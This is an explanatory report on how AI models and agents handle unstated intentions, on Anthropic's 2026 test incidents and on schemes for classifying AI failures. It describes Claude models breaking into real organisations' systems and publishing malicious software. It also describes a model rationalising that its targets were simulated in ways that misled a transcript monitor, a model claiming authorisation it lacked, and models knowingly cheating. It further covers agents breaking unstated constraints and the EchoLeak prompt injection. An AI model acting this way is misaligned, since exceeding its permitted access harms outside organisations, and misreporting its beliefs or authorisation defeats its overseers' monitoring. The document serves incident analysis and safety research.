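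The usual reply is that understanding an intention is different from being built to act on it. Suppose a chess program could work out that its owner wants to lose to her six-year-old. If it still picks the moves most likely to win, the child will lose. Telling the program that its reasoning is faulty won't help, because the fault is in its goal. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the code and corrects the programmer's mistakes.

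Loosemore suggested including code that checks the system's goals against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this and answered that a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a system that must check with the programmers before acting would rewire them before it checks. A mandatory check before an action is safer than a reward for approval afterwards, since the reward gives the system a reason to manipulate whoever approves. But a programming error can disable such a check, as happened with Cursor's Plan Mode.

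The two sides disagree less than it seems about what a clever machine would know. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing his essay as a claim that a superintelligence couldn't understand human values. He says the essay is about how much information it takes to specify what such a system should want. The main disagreement is over whether a system's understanding controls what it does.

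The OpenAI models that wrote "Let's hack" apparently recognised that cheating wasn't what anyone wanted and did it anyway, which supports the reply to Loosemore. But Loosemore was closer to the truth about how language models are designed. A language model has no single goal statement to follow literally, and developers train it partly on people's judgements of whether an answer was what they wanted. Researchers can test how far this makes models act on what people mean.

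### How well models guess

When an instruction leaves something out, models usually rely on context. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested them on building instructions, some of which were incomplete, from two speakers. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out details that a listener could infer. Without any examples to guide them, GPT inferred these details in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. With the other speaker, Literal Lisa, such inferences were often wrong. The models became more erratic with her but still leaned towards the reading that the context suggested, so on this task, at least, they were not literal enough.

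An agent can do little damage in a building exercise. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a tougher test based on 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has seven versions. One gives all the necessary information, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

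When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the context was unclear, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens, perhaps because they were comparing possible data sources, but the extra tokens did not make them more successful. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

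The effect of unclear constraints is the most worrying, because a user may not notice it. An agent that doesn't know the goal often stops or leaves the work unfinished, while one that doesn't know the constraints finishes the job and appears to have succeeded. In the permissions task, for instance, an agent that opened a prohibited credentials file failed on compliance even if it set every permission correctly.

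Huang and colleagues scored each run against the full set of constraints, including those they had hidden from the agent, and deliberately provided tools that broke them. The 73 points therefore show how rarely agents work out an unstated prohibition when a forbidden shortcut is available, rather than how often they disobey. A human contractor who hadn't heard which files were off limits would open some of them too. Each run also had a limit of 300 seconds, which left agents little time to be cautious.

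*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar behaviour in 69 families of server-administration tasks based on real incidents. The tests made the instructions vaguer while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Agents running in OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. The PocketOS agent also mistook its target and went ahead despite how much damage it could do.

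### Why a good guess may not last

A developer may not notice that a prompt omits a requirement if the model happens to guess it correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such omissions in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They then wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements and checked how often the answers met each one.

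The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all old by now. In 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement reliably, meaning in at least 98% of answers. The rate was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. Failures of the second kind are also harder to notice, because a developer can see bad formatting in any answer but will miss an absent visa warning until somebody asks about a trip that needs a visa.

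The guesses were also unstable across model updates. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. A developer whose prompt didn't ask for skimmable answers would have seen the product change without editing anything.

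Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results by having a program search for the requirements worth stating and leave out those the model met anyway. This improved Llama's performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The percentages may not apply to real products, because the requirements came largely from a language model, with human annotators choosing among them, and the study didn't observe developers at work.

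AI companies also change how freely their models guess what users mean. OpenAI's April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 warned that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred users' intentions more liberally, so prompts written for the older models might need changes. Anthropic's 2026 guidance likewise describes newer Claude models as more literal than earlier ones. Both companies are describing their own products, and only relative to earlier models. A more literal model is easier to control with a precise prompt, but it is less likely to fill in what the prompt leaves out.

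### Whether agents ask

An agent that is unsure can also ask for clarification. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 100 programming tasks based on freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a client, played by another model that knew the full requirements. A third model checked the client's replies. The agent then had to build the software without further help and pass every acceptance test.

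The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 67 of the 100 tasks, and the weakest on 39. Li and colleagues also asked each agent questions about what the client wanted, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Small misunderstandings add up when every test must pass. With about five questions per task, an agent with an independent 87.5% chance on each would get all five right only about half the time, though the real errors probably weren't independent and partly correct answers earned half marks. Across the nine models, those that understood the client better tended to build better software (a correlation of 0.89).

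These conditions were favourable to asking. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, and the simulated client never got bored or changed its mind. In AM-Bench, by contrast, the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, and nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth by assuming that an agent that asked would then have done as well as the same system did with full information:

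estimated gain = share of runs that ask × average improvement in those runs

The benefit of clarifying questions depends on how often agents ask them. If full information would raise success by 60 percentage points, the gain is 18 points when 30% of runs include a question and 1.2 points when 2% do. Huang and colleagues found that replies would mainly have helped agents complete unfinished work and would not have prevented most constraint violations. An agent that doesn't suspect a prohibition has no reason to ask about one. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so an operator can influence it without changing the model.

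The earlier *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how much asking questions helps agents and whether they notice that they need to ask. It used GPT-4o to write vaguer versions of 500 reports of software problems from a standard test. When required to question a simulated user about the vague versions, agents solved up to 74% more problems than without asking. With these questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

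Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made the questions optional and mixed vague reports with complete ones. The results depended heavily on the model and on how strongly the prompt encouraged it to ask.

| Model and prompt | Vague reports it didn't ask about | Complete reports it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it could ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking was critical | 18% | 3% |
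| Qwen 3 Coder, told that asking was critical | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking was critical | 6% | 93% |

Qwen never asked questions and Llama nearly always did, so neither distinguished vague reports from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished them well under any of the prompts. Newer models may be better at it. In the test, GPT-4o removed more technical detail from the reports than people usually leave out, which should have made the gaps easier to spot, and the simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one.

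### One command, three readings

Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent, "Cancel Friday's bookings, the kitchen has flooded." A literal agent deletes 40 bookings from the calendar and tells nobody, so the guests turn up on Friday. A liberal agent emails the guests, moves them all to Saturday, promises each table a free dessert, cancels the fish order and tells the waiters to stay at home. The owner wanted the guests emailed, and perhaps the fish order cancelled, but she didn't ask for the desserts. An agent that always checks first asks her, while she is dealing with the flood, whether she means lunch as well as dinner, what reason to give and whether to offer another date.

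None of these habits suits every command. A sensible agent would ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If the owner needs one minute to answer a question and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, whether the agent should ask depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. If the error would take five minutes to fix, guessing loses half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. If it would lead to two hours of phone calls, guessing loses 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At PocketOS, answering a question would have been far less trouble for Crane than the wrong guess was.

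An agent can also reduce the need for questions by looking things up first. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code before asking and needed about four questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder used six to learn roughly as much. The restaurant agent could check the calendar to see whether there is a Friday lunch. An agent can also limit the harm from a wrong guess, for example by drafting the emails for the owner to send.

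Asking questions early helps, but an agent that asks them all at the start may miss some requirements. In the first quarter of the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from their first request. The rest came out later.

Better training could make clarifying questions more useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model according to how far the reply to its question raised the probability it gave to the user's actual goal. If the model gives two readings equal probability and the reply raises the right one to 95%, the question earns a high reward, while a question whose answer doesn't change the probabilities earns none. Across five agents, this training produced a small gain in success, 3.7%, and added only 0.3 steps on average.

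A test that rewards agents for asking clarifying questions also has to penalise needless ones, or an agent could score well by asking about everything. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test for data-science agents, limits them to one question of under 50 words and counts how often they ask when the task is already clear.

The rule for when to ask has a weakness that a better reward may not fix. An agent can only estimate its chance of guessing wrong if it notices that it is guessing. AM-Bench suggests that agents are much worse at noticing a missing prohibition than a missing goal. The restaurant owner will soon find out if the agent doesn't know which Friday she means, but she should tell it in advance if there is a regular guest whose booking it must never cancel.

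## A test wrongly connected to the internet: Anthropic's incidents of 2026

In a series of security tests in 2026, Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. In four incidents, Claude models broke into computers belonging to real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a secret (the flag) on a computer and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic runs such tests before releasing a model to measure how good it is at hacking. It leaves out the safeguards that block hacking in its released models, because they would hide what the model can do. Without them, safety depends heavily on keeping the test environment isolated.

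Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes what each model did.

| Model | Trouble in the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Took control of a machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag | Copied a company's user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
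| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | It spent most of the run trying to publish a package | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, which makes seven runs in all. Each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

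### Errors in setting up the tests

The connection to the internet was a configuration error in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies but doesn't explain what they misunderstood. Irregular's own investigation was still under way at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without more detail, it is impossible to tell whether the error was a slip, in which somebody meant to close the connection and failed, or a mistake, in which each company had planned around a wrong assumption about the other.

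Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and neither was watching the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss something this rare, since its later search of 141,006 runs found only six with intrusions.

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents that it hadn't noticed when they happened. The search missed the Opus 4.6 intrusion from January, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations that it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed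 the intrusions either.

Whoever wrote that Claude had no internet access presumably believed it, since neither company knew about the open connection. But the wording made the configuration error more dangerous. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied when the connection turned out to be open. A statement that there is no internet access does not prohibit using it, and it gives a model a reason to think that any real website it reaches is fake. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write such boundaries as instructions (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

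The exercises had other faults that pushed the models to look elsewhere. Irregular had given Opus 4.7's fictional target a name that a real company was also using. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task once it could no longer reach its target, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

A working way to quit would probably have helped the internal research model too. Anthropic reran parts of its run, restarting the model from a chosen point with some of the text changed. When the instructions included a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

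### How long a false statement is an excuse

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. McKerchar had called OpenAI's case a story about containment more than about an attacker. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after it.

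A model can reasonably start by believing its prompt, but it should change its mind as evidence builds up. Suppose the false statement leaves a model 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and it then meets a series of independent signs, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:5, then 99:25, then 99:125. The probability that the model is on the real internet is 56% after three signs and 97% after five. In practice, each sign would be weaker evidence than this, because security tests often include realistic details, but a model would meet many signs in a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

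Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge the risk to real systems as its run went on. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the malicious package, the model said they might in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, that share had fallen to near zero.

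In the original run, the model wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step it noted that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed this moment and asked for the probability that the target was real, one reply was 5%. They asked why it was going ahead anyway, and it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers should have made it stop and check.

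Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. In one comparison, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time and judged that 79% came from real systems, while the model in the original run clearly said this of 1%. Some of this gap is due to the prompt, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context and so apparently hadn't read the prompt's false statement.

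The evidence for Anthropic's other charge, recklessness, is harder to dismiss. Researchers replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. If a false belief had been the only problem, weakening it should have changed what the model did.

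When researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real, but assumed it had agreed to take part because its website was reachable from the exercise and the name matched. When asked whether it was authorised, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who exactly had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

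Anthropic withdrew its July verdict in September, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the conduct as misaligned, though within limits. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four incidents and no goal beyond finding the flag. Nearly all of this evidence is Anthropic's own, and the company also cites the incidents to argue for slower AI development. However, it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation.

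The biased reasoning also made monitoring less effective. A system that reads transcripts after a run would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled it too. The system flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it read the full transcript, and about 50% when researchers removed the written reasoning.

### Would a sealed test have prevented the harm?

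These four incidents almost certainly wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, because the models would have had no real systems to attack. Anthropic also believes this.

Isolation is less reliable as a general solution. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Some tests also need the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. It reported on August 4 that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online, which could not be blamed on an accidental connection.

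Clearer limits in the prompt would have protected less well than a closed connection. In July Anthropic thought that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits. But in its later experiments, when researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. A rule at the start of the prompt might have more effect than a reminder in the middle of an attack, but it would have to stay effective for hundreds of turns.

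### Would a more careful model have prevented it?

Researchers put different Claude models at the points where the original models had been about to do harm, and counted how often the different models declined to go ahead on the next turn. The figures below are approximate.

| Incident replayed | Original model declined | Opus 5 declined | Mythos 5.1 declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
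| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

The newer models faced the same open connection and misleading prompt, and Mythos 5.1 usually didn't intrude, so the human errors didn't make the intrusions inevitable. But the test covered only one turn, and a model has many more chances to intrude over a run of hundreds of actions.

The internal research model shows how much can depend on luck. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

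Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only when they said that the environment was simulated, which it was. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its victims are real can still do damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did.

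Either change would therefore have prevented at least some of the harm, but closing the connection would have been more reliable. A more careful model is still useful when people don't find an error in time.

How careful Mythos 5 was also depended partly on a human decision. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of them on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic worried that this training made models lazy, and its staff found the other version much more usable, so it released that one. The released version had scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs.

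Anthropic now calls leaving these tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, and a version trained with more of these tasks scored 2. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and it suspects that models also lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. The decision to leave the tasks out gives people a larger part in the failure, but how to divide the blame is a separate dispute.

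### Other companies and the European inquiry

Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, after the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the intrusions because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

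*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

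## Ways of classifying these failures, applied to the cases

In July, Anthropic blamed its test intrusions mainly on how people had set up the tests. In September, it also blamed the models. If a database allowed only one cause per incident, the obvious choice for these incidents would have changed between those months.

Researchers classify failures to count similar ones and look for shared remedies. This works only if the categories separate failures that need different remedies and two people reading the same report choose the same category. Existing schemes differ mainly in which features of a failure they sort by.

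### Cause and timing

Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI systems into eight categories, based on what made them dangerous and whether it happened before or after deployment (release for real use). The four causes are someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, and the system's changes to itself. A bug in the original code is a mistake before deployment. A badly thought-out command is a mistake after deployment, and so is a command that the system mishears, such as "recognize speech" heard as "wreck a nice beach". Environmental causes cover rare accidents, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the computer's memory.

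The same defect can belong in different categories depending on how it arose. OpenAI's flipped sign in 2019 was a mistake made before deployment. In Yampolskiy's hypothetical cancer-curing system, a hacker flipped the sign deliberately after deployment. The distinction is useful because code review might catch a programmer's mistake, while keeping a hacker out takes better security.

The grid is coarse for accidental failures, though. Yampolskiy considered deliberately harmful AI the most important problem, and only two of his eight cells are for mistakes. Nearly all the cases, from Claude's lost words to Amsterdam's welfare model, would have to go in those two cells.

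The best-known descendant of this grid comes from a group based at MIT. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them on three questions:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment?

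Each question also has the answer "other", and coders must choose exactly one answer per question. For entity, "other" covers both risks that arise from people and AI together and risks whose source is unclear. A case where an investigator found that a person and a machine both contributed therefore gets the same label as one where the investigator couldn't tell.

### Four judgements about each failure

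Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, gave each failure a code on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, or impossible |
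| Lifecycle stage | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning |

Agency here means how far people intended the failure. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have foreseen it but nobody did, and intentional if somebody caused it on purpose but without malice, perhaps expecting a milder result.

Scott and Yampolskiy's examples include a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. The software dismissed her as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. They coded this failure as physical harm to an individual, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced in testing. They gave the same codes to an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a container of bear spray. Their category of physical harm runs from inconvenience to death, so readers can't tell from the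 codes which failure was worse.

The agency codes are also hard to predict. Scott and Yampolskiy called it negligent when image software labelled black people as gorillas, which they attributed to missing training data and implicit bias. But they called it accidental when Amazon's hiring software turned out to be sexist, even though people had been warning about biased data for years. They acknowledge that judgements of agency and preventability will always be partly subjective.

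Classifying failures by lifecycle stage is more useful for planning repairs. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a common claim that fixing an error costs ten times more at each successive stage. By that rule, a design error that costs $1,000 to fix immediately would cost $1 million to fix in operation, three stages later. AI systems don't follow this rule very closely. Deleting Grok's old instructions was cheap even in operation, while OpenAI found the goblin reward too late to keep its effects out of GPT-5.5.

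### Technical causes

The AI Incident Database hosts a classification scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures, or GMF. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, presents the scheme as a way to identify technical causes from public reports, which often contain few technical details. ("Open source" here means that the reports are public.) Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely.

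In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. News reports made the system's goal, translation, obvious. Annotators could infer its method and the causes of the failure from earlier translation failures in the database and from what specialists know about such systems. They classified the method as a neural network and the causes as limited training data and distributional bias (roughly, a skewed picture of the world learned from skewed examples).

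These causes may well be right, but they leave out the police, whose decision to arrest him wasn't a technical failure, and whoever decided that the translations were good enough to release. The most common failure labels on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, such as "generalization failure" and "lack of transparency", also describe weaknesses in a system without showing who introduced them. Pittaras and McGregor recognised this limit and planned to add the perspectives of people who study human factors and governance.

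### Chains of causes in agent incidents

Aviation investigators have long used a scheme with several levels, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It starts with the pilot's unsafe act and works back through the conditions that encouraged it and the supervision that allowed it to the organisation that employed everyone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach to agents. They look for three kinds of cause, each of which can lead to the next:

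1. System factors are the same every time someone uses the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding.
2. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, too much access to tools or a misleading web page.
3. Cognitive errors are the agent's own. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly.

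Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" errors to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without implying that agents think as people do. Suppose an agent is adding a payment system to a website. It would be a failure of observation if the agent overlooked existing code and wrote a duplicate, and a failure of understanding if it didn't realise that a subscription means charging the customer again next month.

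They tried the scheme on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an attacker could email a user hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal the user's confidential data without the user clicking anything. The system factor was filtering that missed the instructions, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's reasoning might settle the question, but public accounts don't include it.

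Ezell and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. A badly specified reward, for example, is both a system factor, because developers trained the agent with it, and a contextual factor, because it defines the task. They advise analysts to use whichever category points to a remedy. This is sensible advice for investigating a single incident, but it makes incidents harder to count by category, because two careful analysts can classify the same one differently.

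### Sorting by harm

Other schemes classify failures by harm instead of cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) describes the best-known example, the AI Harm Framework of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The framework separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. It then sorts harm by type, such as financial loss or a violation of human rights. Slattery and colleagues also classify failures by harm, using seven domains and 24 subdomains alongside their three questions about cause.

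Failures that do the same harm can have quite different causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow an example from Paeth and colleagues, in which the same model of self-driving car has two accidents. In one it doesn't cope with unexpected braking, and in the other it misreads a stop sign. The injuries are similar, so the accidents look alike when classified by harm, but an engineer would have to fix a different problem in each case.

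Failures with the same cause can also do very different amounts of harm. OpenAI's goblins and its flattering model both came from rewarding something that only resembled what the company wanted. The goblins were mostly a nuisance, while the flattery could have endangered vulnerable users. Google's misplaced penalty harmed nobody because it affected only a small training run. Classifying failures by harm would separate these three cases or leave some out, even though a team designing rewards could learn from all of them.

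The name of a harm category can also hide a human cause. Slattery and colleagues' subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is defined to include behaviour that people may introduce during design, for example through a reward that the model learns to exploit. The name alone suggests that the machine came up with the goal by itself.

Sidhu and colleagues see no harm in using several classification schemes, since these answer different questions, and the AI Incident Database hosts CSET's scheme, GMF and both of MIT's. They worry more about competing definitions of an incident, because a legal definition determines what companies must report. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, whereas the AI Incident Database also includes near misses.

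### The cases side by side

The table below distinguishes slips from mistakes and records whether each system did as it was told. None of these schemes does either. "Followed" means the system did what its instructions, rule, label or reward called for. Several entries are judgement calls, and most rely on what the organisations themselves have published.

| Case | Where the error entered | Slip or mistake | Who erred | Instructions or reward | Unnoticed for | Check that could have caught it |
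|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's flipped sign, 2019 | Reward code | Slip | Developer | Followed | One night | Reading samples during training |
| Hospital risk score, 2019 | Choice of label | Mistake | Developer | Followed | Years | Comparing illness at equal scores |
| Smart Check, 2023 | Training data | Mistake | Developer | Followed | Until the live pilot | A trial on new applications, without consequences |
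| Cruise, 2023 | Rule for collisions | Mistake | Developer | Followed | Until the crash | Remote approval before moving |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Reward | Mistake | Developer | Followed | Two or three days | A test for sycophancy |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplies instructions | Slip | Operator | Followed | Overnight | Tests on hostile threads |
| Claude's lost words, 2025 | Serving software | Mistake | Operator | Not applicable | Up to ten days | Quality tests on live servers |
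| OpenAI's goblins, 2025–26 | Reward | Mistake | Developer | Followed, then exceeded | Months | Searching rewarded answers for tics |
| Google's penalty, 2026 | Training set-up | Slip | Developer | Followed | Not published | Changing the reasoning and rescoring |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | State file and permissions | Mistake | User and agent | Broke | One evening | A list of what the command would delete |
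| PocketOS, 2026 | Access token | Mistake | Operator, hosting company and agent | Exceeded | Until the deletion | Trying the token on an empty volume |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Network and prompt | Unclear | Anthropic, Irregular and the models | Exceeded | Up to seven months | Checking every route to the internet |

Every row involves human error because the cases were selected for it, so this pattern is not evidence about AI failures in general. The differences between the rows are more informative.

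Most of the systems that followed a bad instruction or reward were not agents. A training reward or a fixed rule largely determines what a system does, so an error in it directly affects the result. An agent has to fill gaps in its instructions with guesses, and it can use its tools to act on those guesses. In all three agent cases in the table, the agent went beyond its instructions or broke them, as did the assistant that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs and the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox.

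Wiener's warning about machines that do exactly what they are told therefore fits the hospital score better than it fits PocketOS. However, this pattern may partly reflect which stories get published, because users have less reason to contact the press when an agent deletes the wrong folder on their own instructions.

James Reason thought that mistakes stay hidden longer than slips, and the table only partly supports him. The flipped sign and Grok's restored instructions each came to light within a day, but the mistakes took anywhere from one evening to several years. Something else must matter too, and it seems to be how easily people could see the results. Grok posted in public, and hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4o. Patients couldn't compare their hospital risk scores with anyone else's, and nobody read most of Anthropic's test transcripts. Even visible results can go unexamined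 if they look harmless, as the goblins did.

People still need to notice incidents even when monitoring is automatic. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors were the first to report 38.3% of incidents.

The checks in the last column have little in common technically, and most would have taken few resources. In many of these cases the organisation already had a check, but it tested the wrong thing. Anthropic ran evaluations that Claude could pass even if it occasionally lost a word. OpenAI tested a model by comparing users' reactions, but it had trained the model to please users. Amsterdam confirmed that its reweighted model was fair on old applications, then found that it was unfair on new ones.

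### Two cases, two schemes

Cruise and PocketOS show how far two schemes can diverge on the same facts. These are reasonable codings, though others are possible.

| | Slattery and colleagues | Scott and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, cause | AI, unintentional | Negligent |
| Cruise, timing | After deployment | Design |
| PocketOS, cause | AI, unintentional | Negligent |
| PocketOS, timing | After deployment | Operation |

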